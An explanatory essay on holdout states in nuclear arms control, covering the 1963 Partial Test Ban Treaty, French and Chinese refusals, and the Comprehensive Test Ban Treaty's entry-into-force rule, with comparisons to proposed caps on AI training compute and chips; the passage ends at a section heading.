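# Holdout states in nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings, and what they imply for AI compute agreements

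## What are event bans, inventory ceilings and holdouts?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, has 126 parties, but France and China never joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids underground explosions as well. It has more ratifications than the 1963 treaty but has never taken legal effect, because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Washington and Moscow negotiated the ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers between themselves. A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement or withholds a ratification that the agreement needs.

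Some proposals for international control of artificial intelligence would limit the computing power used for AI, and they face the same membership problem. The damage a holdout can do depends partly on what an agreement limits and partly on the clause that brings it into effect.

### Limits on acts and limits on holdings

An event ban forbids an act. The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a party that sets one off breaks the treaty however many warheads it owns. An inventory ceiling limits how much of something a state may hold. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. That total counted the warheads on long-range missiles ready for use and one warhead for each heavy bomber.

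An event ban is usually a uniform rule of zero explosions, so a new state can join by accepting the rule, without reopening negotiations. An inventory ceiling is usually an allocated ceiling, whose size the negotiators settle separately for each party or group of parties. The Interim Agreement of 1972, one half of the SALT I package (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710. New START set equal limits for both sides, but the two governments still had to negotiate them, and a third state could hardly have joined without negotiating its own.

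The categories overlap. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, which amounts to an event ban with a threshold, since smaller explosions stayed lawful. A ceiling can also be zero. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids its parties to possess any nuclear weapons, so it limits holdings but applies the same rule to every party. A ceiling is hard to extend to new members when each of them needs a separate number.

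### Training runs and AI chips

An AI model is, physically, a very large set of numbers, its parameters. A training run is the long computation in which a developer's machines adjust those numbers against a mass of data until the model performs well. Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

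6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A run cap limits the FLOP a developer may use in a single training run. Like the 150-kiloton rule, it is an event ban with a threshold. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow the Llama run but forbid one three times as large.

AI chips are the processors that do this arithmetic, many operations at once, and developers wire thousands of them together into clusters. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a newer chip with twice the computing power counts as two. A chip limit restricts the production of advanced chips, the stock in a country, or the number in one cluster. A national limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be the AI counterpart of New START's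 limit of 1,550 warheads.

No treaty so far imposes a chip limit or a cap on the size of training runs. A chip limit would make a large run slower, while a run cap would forbid any run above it, however long the developer was willing to wait. Suppose an H100 in a real training run achieves 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in a little over three months, and one with 10,000 would need about nine and a half.

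### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first settle a treaty's text and adopt it, but adoption does not bind any state, even those that vote for it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, and its negotiations on the comprehensive test ban ended in August 1996 without unanimity, as *30 years later* (2026), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), recounts. The treaty's supporters then took the unusual route of bringing the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which endorsed it that September by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

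A state next signs the treaty, which announces its intention to join. It then consents to the obligations by ratifying, generally after some approval at home; an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate. Decades can pass between signature and ratification. President Bill Clinton signed the comprehensive ban on 24 September 1996, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* marked the thirtieth anniversary of that signature with the treaty still not in force. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede later, which combines signature and ratification in one step.

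In either case the state hands a formal document to the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty's records and tells the other states who has joined. The 1963 treaty has three depositaries, the American, British and Soviet (now Russian) governments, and the 1996 treaty has one, the UN Secretary-General. Tonga handed over its document for the 1996 treaty at a ceremony in New York on 7 July 2026. It was the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) by the CTBTO, the Vienna body that is preparing to run the treaty.

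A treaty becomes law for the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force, and the drafters of each treaty choose the condition for that. A minimum participation rule makes the treaty binding only once a set number, share or list of states has joined. The 1963 treaty needed ratification by three named states, and those states ratified it in a little over two months. The 2017 prohibition treaty needed any fifty states. The 1996 treaty needs all 44 states on a list in its annex, so even 179 ratifications may not be enough. A state on such a list is called a required state. Tonga is not one, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entering into force.

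A party can also leave either test ban if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The 1963 treaty requires three months' notice and the 1996 treaty requires six. The United States used a similar clause in December 2001 to give notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the other half of SALT I, and the withdrawal took effect the following June.

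Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. France and China were outside the 1963 treaty, so they did not break it by testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Members can still change their own dealings with outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them the goods that the treaty controls. A clause that restricts such trade is called a non-party trade measure.

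Article 18 covers states that have signed or ratified a treaty that does not yet bind them. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified must do the same until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. A nuclear explosion would clearly defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to end nuclear explosions, though lawyers can dispute which other acts would defeat a treaty's purpose.

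However, the duty is weak. A signatory can end it with a letter, as the United States did in May 2002, when it told the UN Secretary-General that it would not become a party to the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. Article 18 also does not bring a treaty's institutions and procedures into operation. The comprehensive test ban provides for on-site inspections, but the Arms Control Association points out that they become available only after the treaty enters into force.

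The United States, France and India have never ratified the Vienna Convention. This matters less because governments including those of the United States and India accept parts of it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the convention.

### Four treaties and where they stand

| Treaty | What it limits | Parties | Entry-into-force rule | Status in December 2026 |
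|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | 126 | Ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union | In force since October 1963 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | None in the strict sense until it enters into force; 188 signatures, 179 ratifications | 180 days after ratification by all 44 required states | Not in force; nine required ratifications missing |
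| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | United States, Soviet Union | Exchange of written notices of acceptance | Expired in October 1977 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | United States, Russia | Exchange of instruments of ratification | Expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor |

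The comprehensive ban has had more practical effect than its legal status suggests, since almost every state has stopped testing. IPPNW describes all signatories as compliant, while the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group that campaigns for the treaty, says more cautiously that no state is *openly* violating it. The qualification is needed because President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, and late in 2025 the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). Because the moratorium is voluntary and includes no right of inspection, governments have no agreed way to settle such an accusation.

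New START has expired, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on their strategic forces for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded the week the treaty expired, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. No firmer agreement has followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two governments worked out a new framework. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but there are still no negotiations on ceilings in any format.

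### Three ways of holding out

A state can hold out by staying outside an agreement and continuing the activity it restricts. The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty is a clear current example. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are in the process of joining. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, including the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The treaty still entered into force in January 2021, but it binds only its members, and none of them has nuclear weapons. A state that stayed out of a run cap and kept training larger models would be holding out in the same way.

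A state that withholds a required ratification is a different kind of holdout, because it may not be doing what the treaty forbids. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required keep the comprehensive test ban from taking effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The United States blocks the treaty even though it has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Egypt has never had a nuclear weapon, but its missing ratification has the same legal effect as Russia's. A state can also withdraw its ratification. Russia did so in 2023, after ratifying in 2000, but remains a signatory.

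Other states delay because they expect to get something in return for joining. Ukraine had a large part of the Soviet strategic arsenal on its soil in 1991, and it put off joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it would give up any claim to nuclear weapons, until December 1994. By then it had obtained security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, along with fuel for its power reactors in exchange for the uranium in the warheads. A minimum participation rule that requires specific states to join can strengthen their bargaining position, since the agreement can't take effect without them. The European Union asked states not to bargain in this way when it called in August 2026 for ratification of the test ban "without any preconditions or further delay" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*,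 2026).

While a government is holding out, it is hard to tell whether it is delaying or refusing, because a government that wants a better offer has good reason to act as if it will never accept one. The American position on strategic nuclear ceilings is a current example. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a new era of arms control that includes China, which could be an opening demand or a way to avoid a ceiling without openly rejecting one. Ten months after New START expired, the United States has not opened the talks in which other governments could find out.

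## How did the 1963 test ban gain over 100 members without France and China?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty could take effect without France and China because it needed ratification only by the three governments that had written it. President Charles de Gaulle announced France's refusal on 29 July 1963, and China followed on 31 July. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

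The Soviet draft listed France as an original signatory. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on a meeting during the Moscow talks reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to drop France from that list once the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that France should join after the treaty was concluded. If France had stayed on the list, and the treaty had needed every original signatory's ratification, de Gaulle could have blocked it.

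### The terms of membership

Negotiators had spent eight years trying to ban all tests. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes inspection as the most persistent obstacle. Moscow would accept three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted at least seven. Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute, because each side could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. It also made the treaty easy for other countries to join, since they did not have to admit inspectors or fund an organisation.

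Members promise not to carry out nuclear explosions, or help anyone else carry them out, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or underground if the debris would spread beyond the borders of the state where the explosion takes place. Article III opens the treaty to all states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union are its Original Parties, and it took effect once all three had ratified it. Article IV allows members to withdraw with three months' notice.

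Under Article II, a third of the members can force a conference on an amendment. A majority of all members, including the three Original Parties, must approve the amendment, so each of those three has a veto. The amendment binds every member, even those that voted against it, once a majority that includes all three Original Parties has ratified it.

Having three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow, solved a problem of diplomatic recognition. In 1963 the Western powers did not recognise East Germany, and Moscow did not recognise the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which still claimed to be the government of China. A single depositary would have had to turn one of them away or accept papers from a government it regarded as illegitimate. With three, a government could hand its papers to whichever capital recognised it. East Germany signed on 8 August and ratified on 30 December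 1963. Taiwan signed on 23 August and ratified the following May. Neither appears in the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List*.

East Germany was trying to assert its standing as a sovereign state by signing, according to Time's *Cold War*, a news report from the summer of 1963. Britain responded on 27 August with a formal statement that an unrecognised regime could not gain recognition by signing a treaty or depositing papers. South Korea made a similar declaration about its ratification, as Cameroon and Dahomey (now Benin) did about their signatures. A government could therefore belong to the treaty while denying that some other members were states.

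By the time the treaty entered into force, 108 states had signed it. Much of the later growth came from former colonies and from the successors of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which declared themselves bound by their predecessors' commitments. Montenegro was the most recent, in 2006. The treaty now has 126 members, made up of 125 UN member states and Taiwan.

### Why France refused

By August 1963, France had tested eight nuclear devices, four of them in the atmosphere over the Sahara, but it did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. It was building a new test range in Polynesia because the agreements that ended the Algerian war limited how long it could keep testing in the Sahara.

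France had argued since 1959 that tests should stop only as part of nuclear disarmament. In October 1963 the French Foreign Ministry sent its embassies a fuller version of this argument to use against critics, in the *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963). The ministry objected that the treaty neither destroyed nor limited any weapons and left the existing nuclear powers free to improve theirs underground. It added that the Americans and Russians had already tested so much that they could give up atmospheric tests without endangering their security.

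The last point was fair, since the United States had carried out about forty tests for every French one. It is harder to believe that the appeal to disarmament was sincere. Time remarked that de Gaulle knew the disarmament he was asking for had virtually no chance of happening. The ministry's circular told ambassadors that the government considered it a duty to acquire the modern weapons other countries had. De Gaulle had said at his press conference that without its nuclear force France would lose control of its security and independence.

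President John F. Kennedy tried to persuade France to join by offering to explore alternatives that would make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. States test weapons largely to obtain data, which the United States could in principle supply instead. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, which reached Paris on 25 July, made this offer, acknowledged that signing would deprive France of one source of information about weapons, and asked de Gaulle not to decide yet.

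Three days earlier George Ball, the under secretary of state, had advised against the offer in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*. He thought it would anger West Germany, which would be renouncing tests while its neighbour received American help with a bomb. He also thought other allies would conclude that they could get concessions from Washington by being difficult, and he expected China to demand equivalent help from Moscow. If Kennedy went ahead, Ball wanted him to state from the start that France would have to assign its nuclear force to NATO.

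That condition made a bargain very unlikely. De Gaulle wanted the weapons so that France could act when the United States would not, and he had already turned down American missiles on similar terms. At the start of August, Kennedy told reporters that de Gaulle's press conference had been the only reply so far (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*). A week later, Ball (1963) judged in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. Washington could probably have supplied most of what France stood to learn from testing, but it was unwilling to do so for a force outside its influence, the only kind de Gaulle wanted.

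### Why China refused

China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon in August 1963. It conducted its first test fourteen months later and its first underground test in 1969. Joining the treaty would in practice have meant giving up the bomb, or at least delaying it for years.

China's statement of 31 July rejected the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", a phrase quoted in Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile Nationalist account. Beijing accused the three powers of protecting a nuclear monopoly, because the treaty let them continue to make, stockpile and use the weapons. It called instead for a world summit to abolish nuclear weapons. The first steps would be to remove foreign military bases, set up nuclear-free zones, ban trade in the weapons and end all tests, including underground ones, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese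 Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, the Indian diplomat Sinha (1964) argued that China made its proposal to have a popular excuse for building its own weapons. Sinha quoted the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, telling Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". Indian diplomats were hardly neutral, since India had lost a border war to China a year earlier. Still, China was well advanced towards a bomb when it made the proposal, and it did not offer to pause that work while other governments considered their answer.

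The quarrel with Moscow made the treaty more offensive to Beijing. In 1957 the Soviet Union had agreed to help China build nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese, it cancelled the agreement in June 1959 and refused to hand over a sample bomb. As the test ban came closer, China warned the Soviet government in several memoranda not to accept obligations on China's behalf. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks on the ideological dispute when Harriman arrived in July 1963. The talks with the Chinese collapsed on 20 July, five days before the three powers initialled the treaty.

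There was a good deal of truth in China's suspicion that the treaty was aimed at it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to show Kennedy's aims. In January 1963 he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, and that a treaty without China would not mean much.

The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might make China sign. In April the chiefs listed options ranging from diplomatic pressure to a blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and even the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised against open military force without Soviet cooperation, and pointed out that China might not keep to a treaty signed under duress. In a paper for the Moscow mission, a Pentagon official went as far as raising the possibility of joint American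 and Soviet air strikes.

On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, played down the danger and suggested that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. He also would not agree to isolate Beijing while France stayed out of the treaty, so de Gaulle's refusal to join gave China some protection.

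McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed these discussions as just talk. Burr and Richelson disagree, with some reason, since officials did prepare contingency plans and discussed commando raids with Taiwan that September. But none of the plans went further. A State Department analysis in late 1963 found that a Chinese bomb would not greatly threaten American interests, and by October 1964 President Lyndon Johnson had in effect decided to accept one.

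### The tests after 1963

France and China went on to carry out a combined 69 atmospheric tests, by the usual count. Five of the French tests were safety trials, which check that a warhead will not explode by accident. Tallies differ by a few tests because some count explosions set off together as one.

| State | Tests before 5 August 1963 | Underground tests after | Atmospheric tests after | Last atmospheric test |
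|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 330 | about 700 | 0 | November 1962 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 0 | December 1962 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 0 | September 1958 |
| France | 8 | 156 | 46 | September 1974 |
| China | 0 | 22 | 23 | October 1980 |

None of the 69 tests led a member to withdraw, although Kennedy had told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in June 1963 that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records his advisers' view the following month that a mere refusal to join would be no reason for the United States to leave. When China exploded a bomb on 16 October 1964, the United States stayed in the treaty and continued its own tests underground.

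An earlier pause in testing, made without a treaty, did not last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing from November 1958. France carried out four tests during the pause, and in May 1961 Moscow warned that further French tests might compel it to resume. It resumed that September. France had not tested again since the warning, but its earlier tests at least gave Moscow a reason to cite.

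Ball had predicted in his July memorandum that French tests would not have this effect on a treaty. He thought Khrushchev wanted the agreement, did not fear a French bomb, and would struggle to persuade anyone that it threatened the Soviet Union's supreme interests. Permission to test underground probably mattered at least as much, since leaving the treaty would have given either superpower little that it could not get from underground tests. Ball was less accurate about de Gaulle, who he thought would find it harder to refuse as other countries joined.

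### Why the French and Chinese atmospheric tests stopped

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. Neither could accuse France of breaking a treaty it had never joined, so they relied on general international law. Australia argued that customary law had come to forbid atmospheric tests, that fallout landing on its territory violated its sovereignty, and that closing areas of the Pacific for tests interfered with the freedom of the seas. New Zealand made a similar case, which also covered the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau.

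France replied that the court had no jurisdiction over its national defence and did not appear. On 22 June the judges voted 8 to 6 for an interim order that France should avoid tests depositing fallout on the applicants' territory. France went ahead with its tests that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test zone with a cabinet minister on board, protest boats sailed into the area, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

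On 8 June 1974, the French president's office announced that the programme had advanced far enough for France to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers repeated the commitment over the next few months. On 20 December, the court decided by 9 votes to 6 that these public statements legally bound France. The applicants therefore had nothing left to sue for, and the court did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful.

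The 1974 ruling left France with a duty much like the one it had refused in 1963, at least in the South Pacific, but it came after France's last atmospheric test. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the court refused because the ruling had concerned only atmospheric tests.

The court's order did not stop France by itself, because two more series followed it. In its June 1974 announcement, France attributed the change to technical progress, but it had been testing underground in the Sahara since 1961 and had still chosen to test in the atmosphere in Polynesia. China, which nobody took to court, continued atmospheric tests for eleven years after its first underground one. Being able to test underground allowed both countries to stop atmospheric testing, but it gave them little reason to accept the trouble and expense of doing so. Protest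 and the lawsuits are the most likely reason France moved when it did, while China's decision is harder to explain from the outside.

The treaty contributed indirectly. After 1963 only two countries still tested in the open air, so protesters knew whom to blame. Australia could also cite the treaty's more than 100 members as evidence that the world had come to see such tests as illegitimate.

### Did the treaty spread because it required so little?

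The treaty required almost nothing of most members. Only three of the 108 states that signed in 1963 had ever tested a nuclear weapon. In Time magazine's view, most of the others were using the treaty for their own political purposes. It cited Israel, which was working on a bomb and wanted to look as peaceful as Egypt. Ball had predicted that governments would queue up to show their good intentions. The treaty is a standard example of a broad but shallow agreement because they could do so while giving up very little.

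The three powers did not stop testing either. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 550 tests before the treaty and nearly 1,200 after it. India, a member since 1963, tested underground in 1974 and 1998. Pakistan ratified in 1988 and tested ten years later. Neither had to leave the treaty, because it permits underground tests whose debris stays within the testing country's borders.

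Some members did give something up. The Soviet Union had carried out all but two of its 221 earlier tests above ground or under water, so it had to change how it did almost all its testing. Countries that might have wanted a bomb lost the simplest way to test one. Ball worried that West Germany would come to see the treaty as a promise never to have nuclear weapons. Sweden, which had a weapons research programme at the time, ratified in December 1963.

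The treaty also helped reduce people's exposure to fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, around a twentieth of natural background radiation, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. The treaty was not the only cause of this decline, because the superpowers had set off their last atmospheric tests in late 1962, before they agreed on it. But they never resumed atmospheric testing after the treaty, as they had in 1961 after a pause that began in 1958. Their tests in 1961 and 1962 caused much of the 1963 peak.

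The holdouts tested too little to cancel out this gain. The same committee puts the combined yield of all atmospheric tests at about 440 megatons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain produced about 409 of these, all before the treaty, and the French and Chinese tests that followed added about 31, or 7 percent of the total. Those later tests still exposed people in Polynesia and near the Chinese test site to fallout. But three governments could end most of the world's fallout by themselves, and the hundred or so states that joined them contributed very little to the reduction directly.

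### The attempt to extend the ban in 1991

Many members without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty to cover underground tests too. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed an amendment that would have turned the treaty into a ban on all tests. By March 1989 a third of the members had asked for a conference, which the depositaries then had to call.

The conference met in New York in January 1991. The United States had already made clear that it would block any amendment, and Article II let it do so with its vote alone. The members decided, by 74 votes to 2 with 19 abstentions, that the conference's president should continue consultations, and they did not vote on the amendment itself. The United States and Britain cast the two votes against continuing.

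The vetoes mattered more because an amendment would have bound every member. Lederer lists nine states whose missing ratifications now keep the comprehensive test ban out of force, and seven of them belong to the 1963 treaty: the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and Iran. If Washington, London and Moscow had all supported the amendment, a majority of members could have extended the ban to the five besides the United States and Russia without waiting for each to ratify. Some of the five might have withdrawn with three months' notice, but they would have had to do so openly. Instead, negotiators began work in 1994 on a separate treaty that would bind only the states that ratified it.

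## Why has the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty never entered into force?

Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India announced on 20 June 1996 that it could not join the treaty as it stood, but the list of required states that the chairman of the negotiations presented eight days later still included India.

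*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) gives the most detailed account of how this happened. Rebecca Johnson campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace before reporting on the talks from Geneva, and she is critical of the nuclear powers. But she also interviewed the American, Russian, Chinese and British ambassadors, and much of her case against Article XIV is based on what they told her.

### How the negotiators chose the 44 states

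The treaty enters into force 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has deposited its ratification. These are the states that were taking part in the Conference on Disarmament as members on 18 June 1996 and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The Conference had expanded from 38 to 61 members the day before, and the new members included Israel and North Korea.

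These criteria had some odd results. Bangladesh and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) each had a small research reactor, so the treaty can't take effect without them. The Czech Republic had nuclear power stations but was not a member of the Conference, so its ratification is not required. The condition that members be taking part was meant to exclude Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty.

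The governments that pushed for a strict rule were mainly concerned about eight states. Five were the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of that treaty. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that would have covered only these eight.

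Many delegations disliked the list of eight states. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the three outsiders a kind of official nuclear status, and Egypt and other Arab states would not accept anything that seemed to legitimise an Israeli bomb. India and Israel complained that it singled them out. A longer list based on reactors included the same eight without naming them as a group, but it also let 36 other states block the treaty. Three of those 36, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are among the nine states that block it now.

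### The rival formulas

Most governments wanted a looser rule for entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed ratification by any 65 states, and Australia argued for a similar simple number so that no single country could hold up the test ban. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60 states, and Japan suggested 30. A Swedish draft of 1993 proposed 40, including all five recognised nuclear powers. The United States also considered ratification by those five the minimum.

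Russia, Britain, France and eventually China wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan as well. Britain and France first proposed requiring every member of the Conference to ratify. Russia proposed requiring 65 states, including all those with reactors, and the British and French moved towards that position. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a certain number of ratifications would not guarantee that the countries that mattered would join.

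Several delegations looked for a way to bring the treaty into force even if a required state had not ratified it. The United States suggested that ratifying states could meet after two years and waive the remaining requirements, provided they included the five nuclear powers. Austria proposed that ratifying states could agree to apply the treaty provisionally. Australia and Iran each submitted a draft that combined a list of states with a way to overcome a veto. By the spring of 1996, most members expected a compromise along these lines, according to Johnson.

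The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, based the entry-into-force clause in his first draft of 28 May on a British idea. The clause listed the 37 states that were to host either a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory in the treaty's monitoring network. He later explained that he had meant it as a placeholder that would force the other delegates to negotiate. But Russia announced that it was satisfied and regarded the clause as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it.

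On 20 June Ramaker tried to soften the rule. He proposed that if some of the listed states had still not ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference to decide the matter. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan rejected this. India, the United States, Israel and Japan were interested, but few delegations thought there was time to work it out.

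On 26 June India withdrew its monitoring stations, which should have removed it from any list based on such stations. The delegations met that evening to discuss the clause. Weston reportedly told the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that India was wriggling on a hook. Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. Weston also told the German and Japanese delegates, who wanted a more flexible rule, that their role was only to pay for the treaty. Two days later Ramaker presented the list of 44, which again included India, this time under criteria it could not avoid by withdrawing anything.

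The strict rule may not have been necessary to get a treaty. China wanted to bind India, a neighbour and possible rival, but its ambassador never described India's membership as a condition for signing, though he did say this of China's demands on inspections. Russia may have feared that China would stay out if India did. A former American official told Johnson of a memo in which Russia suggested that the five powers conclude the treaty among themselves and open it to others afterwards. If the official remembered it correctly, Russia would have accepted a treaty without India, and Ramaker gave way to a demand that Russia was ready to drop.

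Britain's reasons are the hardest to understand, because an Indian test posed little direct threat to it. Weston said a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. George Perkovich, an American expert on India's nuclear programme, had warned in early June that making the treaty depend on India would make it a highly contentious issue in Indian politics. President Bill Clinton raised the clause with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon in late June, and the British government told Weston to be more flexible. The new instructions came too late to change anything, and in early July the US government decided that reopening the text was too risky.

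### India's case against the treaty

In 1954 India became the first country to call for an end to nuclear testing, a fact its diplomats repeatedly brought up. In 1996 it mainly objected that the nuclear powers had no intention of giving up their weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, one of three working papers India submitted that January proposed delaying the treaty's entry into force until every party had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years.

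This demand arose from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1995 its members had extended the treaty indefinitely, along with its division between the five states allowed to have nuclear weapons and everyone else. Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* begins with a speech from that year in which India's foreign minister complained that the nuclear powers had never kept their side of the bargain.

India also thought the ban was too narrow. Outlook India reported at the time that the country wanted to remove the word "explosion" so that the treaty would cover every kind of nuclear weapon test. That would have included computer simulations and subcritical tests, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Countries with long records of testing and advanced laboratories could use these methods to keep improving their weapons, while a country that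 had tested only once could not.

Finally, India regarded the entry clause as coercion. According to a United Nations (1996) press release, Ghose argued to the Conference on 20 August that a few countries had changed the clause to impose obligations on India after it had refused to join. She considered it unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its right to decide freely.

American officials thought India was using disarmament as a pretext. John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called linking the test ban to a disarmament timetable a threat to the ban that "wears a benign face" (quoted in Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms*). The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, accused India of opposing the treaty just to keep its nuclear option open, according to RFE/RL (1996).

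This view had some basis. None of the five powers would have agreed to disarm within ten years, so India's condition would have prevented any treaty. Other non-aligned countries became suspicious when India would not help them put disarmament language into the preamble. Ghose herself argued in June that India could not accept limits on its capability while others refused to disarm. A month earlier, Atal Bihari Vajpayee had reportedly authorised nuclear tests as soon as he became prime minister, but his government fell after twelve days, before any took place.

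India was right that the treaty left the nuclear powers a good deal of room for weapons research, and the United States carried out its first subcritical experiment under its new programme in July 1997. India's charge of coercion was legally weaker, since a treaty can't bind a state that does not ratify it, and Ramaker put on record that Article XIV left each country free to decide. But India was worried about political pressure. The article provides for a conference on ways to speed up ratification if the treaty is not in force after three years, and Indian diplomats feared that this could lead to sanctions. Ramaker had to give a separate assurance that it could not.

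On 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty should enter into force after any 65 ratifications, apparently dropping the link to a disarmament timetable. She warned that India would block the text if its own ratification remained a condition. This suggests that India might have let the treaty pass with a different Article XIV, though it still would not have joined. The other delegations told India that the text was closed, then reopened it for China, which wanted to require more votes before inspectors could enter a country.

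### From Geneva to New York

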